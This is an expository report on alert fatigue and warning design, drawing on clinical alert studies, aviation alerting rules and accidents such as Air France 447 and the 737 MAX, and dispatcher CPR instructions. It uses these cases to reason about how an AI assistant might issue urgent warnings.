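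Judgements of which overrides are appropriate also vary. In two of the intensive-care studies, reviewers judged 82% and 0% of the overrides of interaction alerts to be appropriate. That gap probably reflects the reviewers' criteria as much as the doctors' decisions. But all five studies that looked for harm from inappropriate overrides found more adverse drug effects.

### Why a good detector can give mostly false warnings

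The positive predictive value (PPV) of a warning system is the share of its warnings that turn out to be true. It depends on the accuracy of the detector and on how common the problem is:

*PPV = s·b ÷ [s·b + (1 − q)·(1 − b)]*

The base rate *b* is the share of cases in which the problem is real. The sensitivity *s* is the share of real cases that set off a warning, and the specificity *q* is the share of harmless cases that do not.

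Suppose that 1 case in 100 is real and that a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are real, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 10% of the 9,900 harmless cases, which makes 990. Only 90 of its 1,080 warnings are true, or about 8%. The same detector does much better where the problem is more common:

| Real cases | Share of warnings that are true | Warnings per real case caught |
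|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 112 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 1.1 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the PPV. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026), on an AI model for intensive care, calls this measure the "number needed to evaluate".

One way to make more of the warnings true is to make the detector more specific. At a base rate of 1 in 100, cutting false alarms from 10% to 0.9% of harmless cases would make half of the warnings true. Another way is to use the detector only where the problem is likely, which raises the share of true warnings without any change to the software. Emergency staff told Johansson and colleagues that less experienced teams did the opposite, connecting patients to monitors without thinking about the purpose.

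The base rate of emergencies is even lower for an assistant that listens in a home. If a family has one real emergency in ten years and the assistant raises one false alarm a month, fewer than 1% of its warnings will be true, even if it never misses an emergency.

Under the rule *p > c/B*, a warning with a low PPV can still be worth giving if the interruption is minor. Looking up at a monitor takes a nurse a few seconds, so it is worth doing for a 1-in-12 chance that a patient is dying. A warning that makes a surgeon stop operating has to be right far more often.

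### Repetition, overload or distrust?

Clinicians may stop responding to alerts because they get used to a repeated signal, have too much to deal with, or reasonably conclude that the source is unreliable. The remedy depends on the cause. A new design might restore attention to an alert that has become too familiar, but it would not help with one that is usually wrong.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested repetition and overload as explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and contained about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a vaccine was due) and 326,000 drug alerts.

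Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that acceptance did not decline over time, as it should have if repetition dulls the response. They did find signs of overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians with more visits accepted reminders just as readily, so the overload came from the number of reminders at one visit rather than the total amount of work. However, clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit overload. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts themselves, so those alerts were a poor test of what changes acceptance.

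Ignoring reminders may also cause the repeats, since a clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again at the next visit. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand. The effect of repeats is therefore at least as consistent with distrust as with overload.

Repetition may take longer to have an effect. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of on-screen alerts for recruiting patients into a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital for 18 months after it introduced a new records system. The override rate rose after about a year and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Doctors who received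 more alerts showed a larger rise. The study had no control group, so something else at the hospital could have caused the change.

Distrust would explain why staff respond so much faster to some alarms than to others. In the Swedish emergency departments, the median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for lesser ones. Technical alarms rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. Johansson and colleagues estimate that 250 extra alarms an hour would add about 2 seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to the response to a lesser one. A nurse in the study compared the constant alarms to the boy who cried wolf, but some staff believed that they and their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms. Comparing response times for severe and lesser alarms is not entirely fair, because a lesser alarm falls silent when the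 patient's readings return to normal, so staff have less reason to hurry.

However, clinicians also distrust useful alerts. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, they overrode useful kidney alerts as often as largely useless allergy alerts. They may have judged the system as a whole and distrusted its good alerts because of its bad ones. Overall, distrust and the number of alerts at one time seem to matter more than repetition, although none of these studies varied the accuracy of alerts while keeping their number constant.

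### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study automation divide trust in a warning system into compliance, which means acting when it warns, and reliance, which means relaxing when it does not. In principle, false alarms weaken compliance and missed events weaken reliance. Someone using the detector in the example is right to comply little and rely heavily, because only 8% of its warnings are true and it missed only 10 real problems in the 8,920 cases where it gave no warning.

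Relying too much on monitors is also dangerous. Some of the Swedish staff said that monitors gave them a sense of security, and that taking a patient off one could be a harder decision than leaving the patient on it. But a monitor can also be silent because it has stopped checking for problems. In San Francisco, if noise disturbed the heart signal for long enough, the monitor stopped detecting any abnormal rhythms, including deadly ones. It sounded a foghorn tone to warn staff, but they had to notice it among all the other alarms. An assistant that has lost its microphone or camera should make that obvious, because its user may otherwise think the silence means nothing is wrong.

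### Alerts that changed nothing or did harm

One way to prevent overrides is the hard stop, an alert that a doctor cannot get past. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard stop on prescriptions combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can increase the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, doctors in the alert group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

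This was a success judged by override rates, but the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the alert group had to wait for one of the drugs when they needed it. None of them came to harm. A doctor can dismiss an ordinary false alarm in seconds, but a mistaken hard stop delays the patient's treatment.

Other alerts have changed what doctors do without helping patients. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, to care with or without an alert. The NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* reports that within 14 days, the injury had worsened or the patient had needed dialysis or died in 21.3% of cases with alerts and 20.9% without (relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.13). Physician's Weekly reports that the alerts led to slight changes in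 care, including more urine tests and better documentation.

At the two non-teaching hospitals among the six in the trial, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. This difference in one part of a neutral trial could be due to chance, but the researchers took it to be real. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024), a meta-analysis, mentions unnecessary intravenous fluids as one possible cause. Across the studies it pooled, alerts did not clearly reduce deaths. They may have slowed the worsening of kidney injury, and patients with alerts had more dialysis. Machine-learning alerts are not automatically better, as a Copenhagen trial with emergency dispatchers showed no significant benefit.

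### Fewer and more specific alerts

More specific alerts might do better. A later trial, *Automated, medication-targeted alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested alerts about particular drugs that patients with kidney injury were taking. The same combination of bad outcomes occurred in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% without (p = 0.09). Patients on one class of stomach-acid drugs benefited significantly, but those on two other classes of drug did not. This result is better than the general alert's, but it is only suggestive.

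Evidence about prescribing is stronger. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. Alerts improved prescribing in 8 of the 13 randomised trials and in a larger share of the other studies, which had weaker designs (50 of 56). Only three of the randomised trials reported on patient outcomes, and two of those found a benefit.

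One trial in the review directly tested the use of fewer alerts. Nine Dutch intensive care units limited their drug-interaction alerts to combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients. After adjustment, staff gave these combinations 12% less often. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial partly compared selective alerts with none.

A specific alert can work even when it interrupts. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026) describes a pop-up for doctors treating bacterial sinusitis. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and doctors typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. This was a before-and-after study, but supportive care for the same illness hardly changed (66% and 71%), so a general improvement in care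 is a less likely explanation.

For bedside monitors, the simplest remedy is to fit the alarm limits to the patients. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reviews one study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43% without any loss of safety. It is less clear whether attention then recovers. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025), staff in two intensive care units responded no faster after a programme against alarm fatigue. Average response time went from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in the children's unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the adult unit. These averages exclude responses that took more than 20 seconds, which are the ones that matter most, so there was little room for improvement.

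Another approach is to rank alerts by urgency, as the Swedish monitors do with their different beeps. The quick response to severe alarms there is encouraging, but no one compared it with a system without ranks. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), an interview study, proposes that an alert should interrupt only as much as the danger and the clinician's current work justify. It also found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to improve care. Useless alerts can stay in use for a long time under the administrators' definition. Aircraft designers go further than ranking and hold back some warnings during critical phases of flight, a practice known as inhibition.

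### Do people ignore quiet alerts?

Quieter alerts may go unnoticed. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied an alert that reminded staff at seven cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. It appeared as both a pop-up and a quiet entry in a list. When staff acknowledged that they had done the screening, they used the pop-up 84.7% of the time. But this wasn't a fair test of the quiet version, because the pop-up appeared as soon as staff opened the patient's record and came back if they postponed it.

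*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two ways to alert clinicians to suicide risk. A statistical model picked out neurology patients whose estimated risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%. In about half of these patients' visits, a pop-up suggested that the clinician assess the patient's risk. In the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to move the cursor over them to see the same suggestion. Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up (121 of 289) and 4% of visits with the side panel (12 of 307).

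So the objection is largely right about a message in a side panel. A quiet message may do better where the person is already looking. In the Seoul system, alerts appeared under the line where the doctor was typing the prescription, without a pop-up. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, which is towards the lower end of the range in other hospitals. This comparison is indirect. Bell and colleagues found no randomised trial of purely passive prescribing alerts, but all four non-randomised studies they found reported better prescribing.

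However, clinicians can respond to an alert without the patient benefiting. In the tobacco study, staff acknowledged the screening alert in 55% of visits but recorded the patient's answers in only 32%. Doctors acted on a second alert, which prompted them to discuss treatment, in 87% of visits, but only 2% of visits ended with a referral to the stop-smoking clinic. In the suicide trial, clinicians documented an assessment in only about half of the pop-up visits where they had decided to do one. The model's estimates implied about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients, but the researchers found none on record in either group. The trial therefore cannot show whether the pop-up protected anyone, and the model may have overestimated the danger.

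The pop-up also had the advantage of being rare, since only 8% of visits triggered either version of the alert. If it had appeared at every visit, clinicians might well have learned to dismiss it. An assistant for professionals should likewise speak aloud only when the danger is serious and the person can do something about it, and show everything else next to the step it concerns.

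## What did aviation learn about ranking, suppressing and wording warnings?

An aircraft manufacturer has to show a regulator how its cockpit alerts work, alone and in combination, before an airliner can carry passengers. The main US requirement is 14 CFR 25.1322. Its current version comes from *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) updated older standards to reflect new cockpit technology. Europe adopted a matching rule in 2011, but EASA, the European regulator, reports that authorities still interpret the shared text differently.

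### Levels of urgency

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) contains the rule that ranks alerts by how soon the crew must notice a problem and respond to it. An advisory circular, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), explains how a manufacturer can comply.

| Level | Crew must notice | Crew must respond | Colour | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two |
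| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two |
| Advisory | When they next scan the display | Perhaps, later | Not red or green | Usually sight alone |

Alerting pilots through two senses is a sensible precaution against inattentional deafness, since a pilot who misses a chime may still see a light. The circular also restricts what can become an alert. The crew may not need to know that a sensor has failed if others like it still work, but they do need to know if it was the only one.

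When several alerts occur at once, time-critical warnings, such as those for windshear or approaching ground, come first, followed by other warnings, then cautions and advisories. Only one audible alert should play at a time, and it should normally finish before another starts. But a more urgent alert must interrupt it if waiting would delay the crew's response. The system can then repeat the interrupted alert if the problem remains.

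Some faults set off several alerts at once. When the combination calls for a different procedure than the individual alerts do, the circular suggests replacing them with a single "collector message". For example, losing two hydraulic systems calls for a different checklist than losing one. Two separate messages could send the crew to the wrong checklist twice, so the system should replace both with one message about the double failure.

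The circular is not binding, and the FAA based it largely on its own and the industry's experience. Its advice to use fewer than ten distinct tones, for instance, is a rough interpretation of studies with differing results. But experience is fairly good evidence in aviation, because investigators examine failures in detail.

### What the crew is not told during take-off

The FAA recommends inhibiting (holding back) an alert when it could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to respond, when the information is unnecessary, or when a single higher-level alert can replace several. The manufacturer has to document that delaying or suppressing the alert does not reduce safety.

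Suppose that a hydraulic pump fails during a take-off roll at 130 knots, when the aircraft is already going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. This is a hypothetical cockpit, since the exact limits vary between aircraft, but it follows the logic of the circular:

- **At 130 knots**, a sensor detects low pressure. The system classifies the fault as a caution, which would normally mean an amber light, a chime and a line of text. It withholds all of these, because a pilot who looked down or tried to stop would be in more danger than one who took off with a failed pump.
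- **During lift-off and the first part of the climb**, the crew still knows nothing about the pump and flies the aircraft as usual.
- **At a preset height**, the inhibition ends. If the pressure is still low, the light, chime and text appear together, and the text directs the crew to the right checklist.
- **If the pressure has recovered by then**, no alert appears, because the condition no longer exists.

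If the pump had failed while the aircraft was still taxiing, the crew would have received the caution at once and could have returned to the gate. If windshear struck during the climb, a time-critical warning would sound even while the system was still holding back the pump message.

In the deferral formula, the harm from interrupting (*c*) is very high for less than a minute, while the loss from waiting (*f(t)*) barely grows. The designers make that judgement in advance, with time to think, and the aircraft only has to detect the phase of flight. Crews similarly avoid non-essential talk in critical phases. Detecting the phase would be much harder for an assistant in an operating theatre, because no airspeed or altitude reading marks the moment when a surgeon starts to clamp an artery.

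Pilots can also inhibit some alerts manually. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes how pilots who fly low sometimes switch off the terrain warning system because its alerts become a nuisance. If the weather then worsens and they lose track of where they are, they can fly a working aircraft into a hillside. The FAA circular calls for a clear and unmistakable indication for as long as an alert is manually inhibited. A nurse who mutes an assistant for ten minutes should likewise be able to see that it is still muted.

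### Why the aircraft does not explain itself

Most alerts make the crew look for more information. A chime draws their attention, a message identifies the fault, and a checklist gives the steps to take. This takes too long when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so a time-critical warning has to make sense on its own. The FAA recommends a distinctive voice message, tone or both, plus a visual message directly in front of each pilot. Its examples include "Pull up" and "Climb, climb".

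Warnings use commands such as "Pull up" partly because they are quick to say and put the action first. The immediate response is also the same whatever the terrain looks like, so a description would add little that the pilot could use in the time available. Commands are also useful for avoiding collisions because the systems in two approaching aircraft can coordinate, telling one pilot to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who heard only "Traffic ahead" would have to guess what the other pilot was about to do.

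Some time-critical messages, however, are descriptions, such as "Windshear" or "Sink rate", which means the aircraft is descending too fast. A ground-proximity system can start with a description, which gives the pilot a chance to understand and correct the problem, and move on to a command when the margin becomes too small for that.

In the circular, the FAA also says that a warning voice may sound urgent, but advises against a tone of tension or panic, which crews from different cultures may misinterpret. The content of the message should be enough without that tone. Sounds should build up over 20 to 30 milliseconds to avoid startling the crew. A terrain warning should repeat until the danger has passed, but a windshear or collision-avoidance message should not repeat if repetition would interfere with the pilot's response.

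### Commands and descriptions when the advice is wrong

A command relies on the system having diagnosed the problem correctly. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane (the small wing at the back) in another eight, and not at all in the other four.

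One group of pilots had no decision aid, another had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the third had a command display that recommended what to do. The aids were right 70% of the time. Recovering from a tailplane stall requires roughly the opposite of the actions used for a wing stall, so a wrong diagnosis could lead a pilot to do the wrong thing.

Both displays helped pilots when accurate but made them perform worse than the unaided group when inaccurate. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the pilot was unfamiliar with the icing condition. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, including Sarter, 2002) reports that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. The aided rates combine the two displays.

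The figures make it possible to estimate how reliable an aid has to be before it is worth having. If *r* is the share of cases in which it is right, the expected stall rate is:

*18%·r + 89%·(1 − r)*

At the study's reliability of 70%, the stall rate would be about 39%, compared with 30% without any aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This is a rough estimate from a small study, and Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates as an example, so they may not represent every condition. But it shows that an adviser can usually be right and still make things worse overall, if its mistakes do more harm than its correct advice does good.

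Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues would choose a command when the pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. Bragg and colleagues' position seems more useful because no aid is perfectly reliable, and "Pull up" clearly helps a pilot three seconds from the ground more than a map does.

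Commands should lead to faster action because the pilot doesn't have to work out a response from a diagnosis. This claim rests on reasoning about how people decide, and neither publication reports response times. Experiments directly support the finding that wrong commands mislead more than wrong descriptions. Bragg and colleagues also propose a display that continuously shows how reliable the icing system is, which might help pilots decide when to disregard it.

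### Air France 447: a warning that stopped too soon

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

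*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, reports that the words "Stall, stall" sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected. The warning returned 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot kept making nose-up inputs when he needed to lower the nose.

Then the warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. To prevent false alarms, the software ignored the sensors that measured the wings' angle to the air when all the airspeed readings were below 60 knots, because slow airflow can make those sensors inaccurate. But the aircraft was now so nose-high, and falling so steeply, that its airspeed probes registered less than 60 knots.

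When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. From inside the cockpit, lowering the nose, which was the right action, seemed to cause the problem, and raising it seemed to fix it. The captain returned from his rest at about the time the warning first stopped, so the on-and-off signal probably made it harder for him to work out what was happening.

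The faulty logic cannot have been the main reason for the crash, since the crew had already failed to act on 54 seconds of correct warning. BEA thinks it was almost certainly too late to recover by the time the captain came back. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to treat the stall warning as false. It can sound briefly in turbulence when there is little danger, and pilots had minimal exposure to it in training.

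The flight director, which shows green crossbars that a pilot follows to steer the aircraft, may have made matters worse. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed and reappeared several times without any action by the crew, which made them look trustworthy. Their instructions contradicted what the co-pilot needed to do to escape the stall. If he followed them, he was obeying a wrong command over a correct description of the problem, but the investigators could not establish whether he did.

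The crew also faced a rapid succession of messages about the consequences of the failures, such as the loss of the autopilot and some flight protections. None indicated that the airspeed readings were unreliable, even though several computers had detected the inconsistency. The system ranked the messages by priority, but this did not identify the cause, and it made the display change so quickly that it was harder to follow.

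BEA recommended that the European regulator review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds and consider requiring a dedicated visual stall indication. It said the flight director should either disappear or give suitable instructions during a stall warning. It also wanted the regulator to study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect this kind of underlying problem. Finally, it called for pilot training that includes real surprises, because the usual exercises were repetitive and familiar.

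An assistant should not end an active warning just because it has stopped receiving data. The FAA rule requires an alert to disappear when its cause is gone, but a lost signal is not evidence that the cause is gone. If an assistant has told someone that a patient is not breathing and then loses the audio, it should keep the warning until it has evidence that the patient is breathing.

### A flood of messages

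A crew can sometimes cope with a very large number of alerts if the aircraft stays under control. In November 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas A380 soon after it left Singapore, damaging many other systems. Messages about the failures kept appearing, but five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, so some could work through the messages while others flew and checked. The crew spent around 50 minutes on the procedures before landing safely, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had less than a tenth of that time. The Australian investigators' recommendations mainly concerned the engine and the damage such a burst can do.

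Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX gave the clearest evidence about simultaneous alerts. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

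The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019) examines the alerts on both flights and how pilots respond to several alerts at once. On each flight, the false reading from one sensor made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the same false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, while the pilots were still dealing with the false stall warning and doubtful instruments.

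Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the nose-down movement and promptly follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS was moving. In practice, three crews responded in three different ways:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, the captain noticed the automatic movement and used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor. He turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew landed safely.
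- On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes of automatic inputs. The crew countered it each time, but did not fully counter the last few.
- The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft still tended to dive, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

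By the time of the third response, the FAA had already changed the official procedure following the first crash. The new text accurately described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the switches in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight, but this was not enough to save the crew.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause that movement, so the test pilots experienced the dive without the shaking column or the disagreeing instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts would affect a crew. The board worked from preliminary accident reports, but its criticism is of the test design and does not depend on every detail of the crashes.

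The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and other manufacturers should do the same for their aircraft. The FAA should inform foreign regulators, develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. It should also set design standards for diagnostic tools that direct a crew to the most important action, then require those tools in airliners.

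The icing experiment gives reason for caution about the last proposal, a tool that tells the crew what to do. Such a tool has to find the real fault first, and if it had relied on the same bad sensor, it might have issued a clear but wrong command. A safer design would start by comparing the sensors. On the Lion Air flight, they differed by about 20 degrees, enough to report a disagreement but not necessarily to identify the faulty sensor. In such a case, the system should describe the conflict and recommend only actions that are safe whichever sensor is right.

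An assistant's designers could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. An instruction that works in a quiet laboratory may fail when a monitor is beeping, a colleague is shouting and a second device is giving different advice.

### A fixed list of messages and an open-ended one

The comparison with aviation is weakest in how much the listener already knows. "Pull up" works as a two-word warning because the pilot has practised the manoeuvre. The FAA assumes that training, checklists or basic flying skill will supply whatever an alert leaves out. An equally short command, such as "Start compressions", may mean nothing to someone who has never learned CPR and does not know where to put their hands.

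This also limits what we can learn from the icing experiment. A status display works for pilots because they can turn a diagnosis into an action. A surgeon or paramedic can often do the same, so an uncertain assistant might tell them what it has observed and leave the decision to them. A bystander who hears only that a patient is in cardiac arrest may still not know what to do. The assistant may have to give her a command that could be wrong, so it matters a great deal which commands would be harmless if they were wrong.

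An aircraft also has a fixed set of messages, unlike a language model. Its manufacturer can check that each message leads to the right procedure, and can test likely combinations in a simulator. Testing combinations is already a lot of work, since even 100 messages make 4,950 possible pairs. A language model can produce an unlimited number of new sentences and may word the same danger differently each time, so no one can test them all or rehearse a response to each one.

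For a trained team, designers could have a language model interpret the situation but choose its urgent messages from a short list that the team has practised, and use its own words only when there is time for a conversation. The assistant that Hsu and colleagues trained to warn simulated drivers chose from sentences written in advance. A fixed list makes a message easier to recognise, but the model can still choose the wrong one. A fixed list also doesn't help much without practice. The crew of Air France 447 heard one of the plainest warnings in aviation for almost a minute and did not lower the nose.

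## Which words get a frightened person to act?

Emergency dispatchers also work from a fixed list of messages, but they read it to people who have never rehearsed a response. The best-studied case is cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Until an ambulance comes, a bystander can keep some blood moving with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which for an untrained person means pressing hard and fast on the middle of the chest. In dispatcher-assisted CPR, the caller does this by following spoken instructions from a dispatcher, who usually can't see the patient. Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 studies of real calls in *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* and put the fall in survival at 7–10% for every minute without help.

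### How an emergency call runs

*European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor et al., 2025) sets out the current European procedure. The dispatcher asks whether the patient is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher assumes a cardiac arrest and starts giving instructions. Researchers have tried other ways of questioning callers, but none has done better than these two questions.

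The word "normally" matters because 30–60% of patients in cardiac arrest gasp, snort or moan, mostly at the start, and callers often take this for a sign of life. The father on the kitchen floor may be one of these patients. If in doubt, the rescuer should assume a cardiac arrest and begin compressions. These carry a small risk for someone whose heart is still beating, but delay is far more dangerous. A mistaken command to start compressions therefore does little harm, unlike a wrong command to a pilot with ice on the tail.

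People who find someone unresponsive should now call emergency services immediately, put the phone on speaker and check the person's breathing while they wait for an answer. Under the 2021 guidelines, they were supposed to check breathing before calling.

Dispatchers should assume the caller doesn't know CPR and ask for chest compressions only, without rescue breaths. The caller puts the heel of one hand in the centre of the chest and the other hand on top, keeps both arms straight, and presses down 5–6 cm, 100–120 times a minute, letting the chest rise fully each time. Once compressions have begun, the dispatcher asks whether there is a defibrillator at the scene. If there isn't, the dispatcher sends someone to fetch one only when a second person is present. The dispatcher keeps coaching until the ambulance crew takes over.

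Patients seem to benefit when dispatchers give CPR instructions. Smyth and colleagues report that the odds of surviving to leave hospital were 1.67 times as high with dispatcher-assisted CPR as without instructions. How to phrase the instructions is much less certain. Bray (2025), writing for the international committee that reviews the evidence behind national guidelines, strongly recommends compression-only instructions but finds too little evidence to support even a good practice statement on improving them.

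Real emergency calls show how much depends on the way a dispatcher interprets a hesitant answer. In *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (2015), Alfsen, Møller and colleagues analysed 21 Danish calls, including 13 in which the dispatcher missed the arrest. In one successful call, a nursing-home worker said that a resident had fallen and was turning blue. When the dispatcher asked whether he was breathing, the caller said "Well" and stopped. The dispatcher took the hesitation as a no and told the caller to start CPR. In one of the missed cases, a woman answered the same question about her husband with "Yes, I hope" in a trembling voice. The dispatcher went on to ask about the colour of his face, and she hung up.

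Alfsen and colleagues conclude that a dispatcher has to assess the patient, instruct the caller and calm the caller in the same conversation. They also found dispatchers relaxed when the caller was a health professional. One such caller described a patient as "fairly unconscious" and breathing now and then, and the dispatcher ended the call without recognising the cardiac arrest. An assistant that knows its user is a nurse should still ask the two questions.

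### The first questions

Scripted questions can conflict with what the caller wants to say. In *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2024) examined 38 English calls about patients who were alive when the call began but whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital. The calls opened with quick yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient was breathing and awake. In half of them, the caller started explaining the problem while the dispatcher was still asking these questions, and the two talked across each other.

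When asked whether the patient was breathing, one caller said "yes well", then added that the patient had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The dispatcher moved on to the next question, apparently satisfied with the "yes". Another caller was asked three times before admitting that the patient was inside a pub and the caller was outside. An assistant should treat a slow or qualified yes as a possible no, and make sure that the person answering can see the patient.

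The grammar of a question may also affect how long the answer takes. Riou (2017), in *‘Tell me exactly what’s happened’*, studied 188 calls in which the dispatchers' script was "Okay, tell me exactly what happened." Some dispatchers said "what's happened" instead, and their callers were more likely to give a brief report than a story (adjusted odds ratio 4.07). Reports took 9 seconds, compared with 18 for stories, and dispatchers who got a report sent an ambulance after 50 seconds rather than 58.

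This makes sense, because "what happened" is a question about past events, while "what's happened" is about a result that still matters now. But Riou linked the wording to shorter answers, and shorter answers to faster dispatch, without showing that the wording saved eight seconds.

### Can a distressed caller follow instructions?

Many people who are crying or screaming still start chest compressions. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, Tuffley, Folke and colleagues (2023) studied 655 calls in the Copenhagen region in which the dispatcher recognised a cardiac arrest and nobody had yet begun CPR. Trained listeners judged 211 of the callers (32%) to be emotionally stressed. Of these, 62% were crying, 38% were screaming and 49% were not paying attention because of their distress.

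Chest compressions began in 76.8% of the calls with a stressed caller and 73.9% of the others. Stressed callers took slightly longer to start (a median of 164 seconds, compared with 146 for the others), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison is biased against the stressed callers because only 2% of them were health professionals, compared with 33% of the others. But it is also biased in their favour because it excludes every call in which the dispatcher failed to recognise the arrest. Distress can cause that failure, as it may have done with the woman who hung up. Stressed callers also reported more obstacles to CPR (58%, compared with 43% of the others), most often that they could not move the patient.

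Even so, an assistant in the kitchen should tell the daughter what to do without waiting for her to calm down. The Copenhagen dispatchers were more likely to encourage stressed callers than other callers throughout the call (62% vs. 54%) and to tell them how fast and how deep to press (65% vs. 57%), which may be part of the reason the stressed callers did as well as the others.

### "We are going to do CPR"

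The best-known study of dispatchers' wording, *‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018), analysed 424 calls in which the dispatcher had recognised a cardiac arrest, the caller was with the patient and paramedics later attempted resuscitation. When dispatchers presented CPR as about to happen ("we are going to do CPR"), 97% of callers agreed, compared with 84% when they presented it as necessary ("we need to do CPR") and only 43% when they asked about willingness ("do you want to do CPR?").

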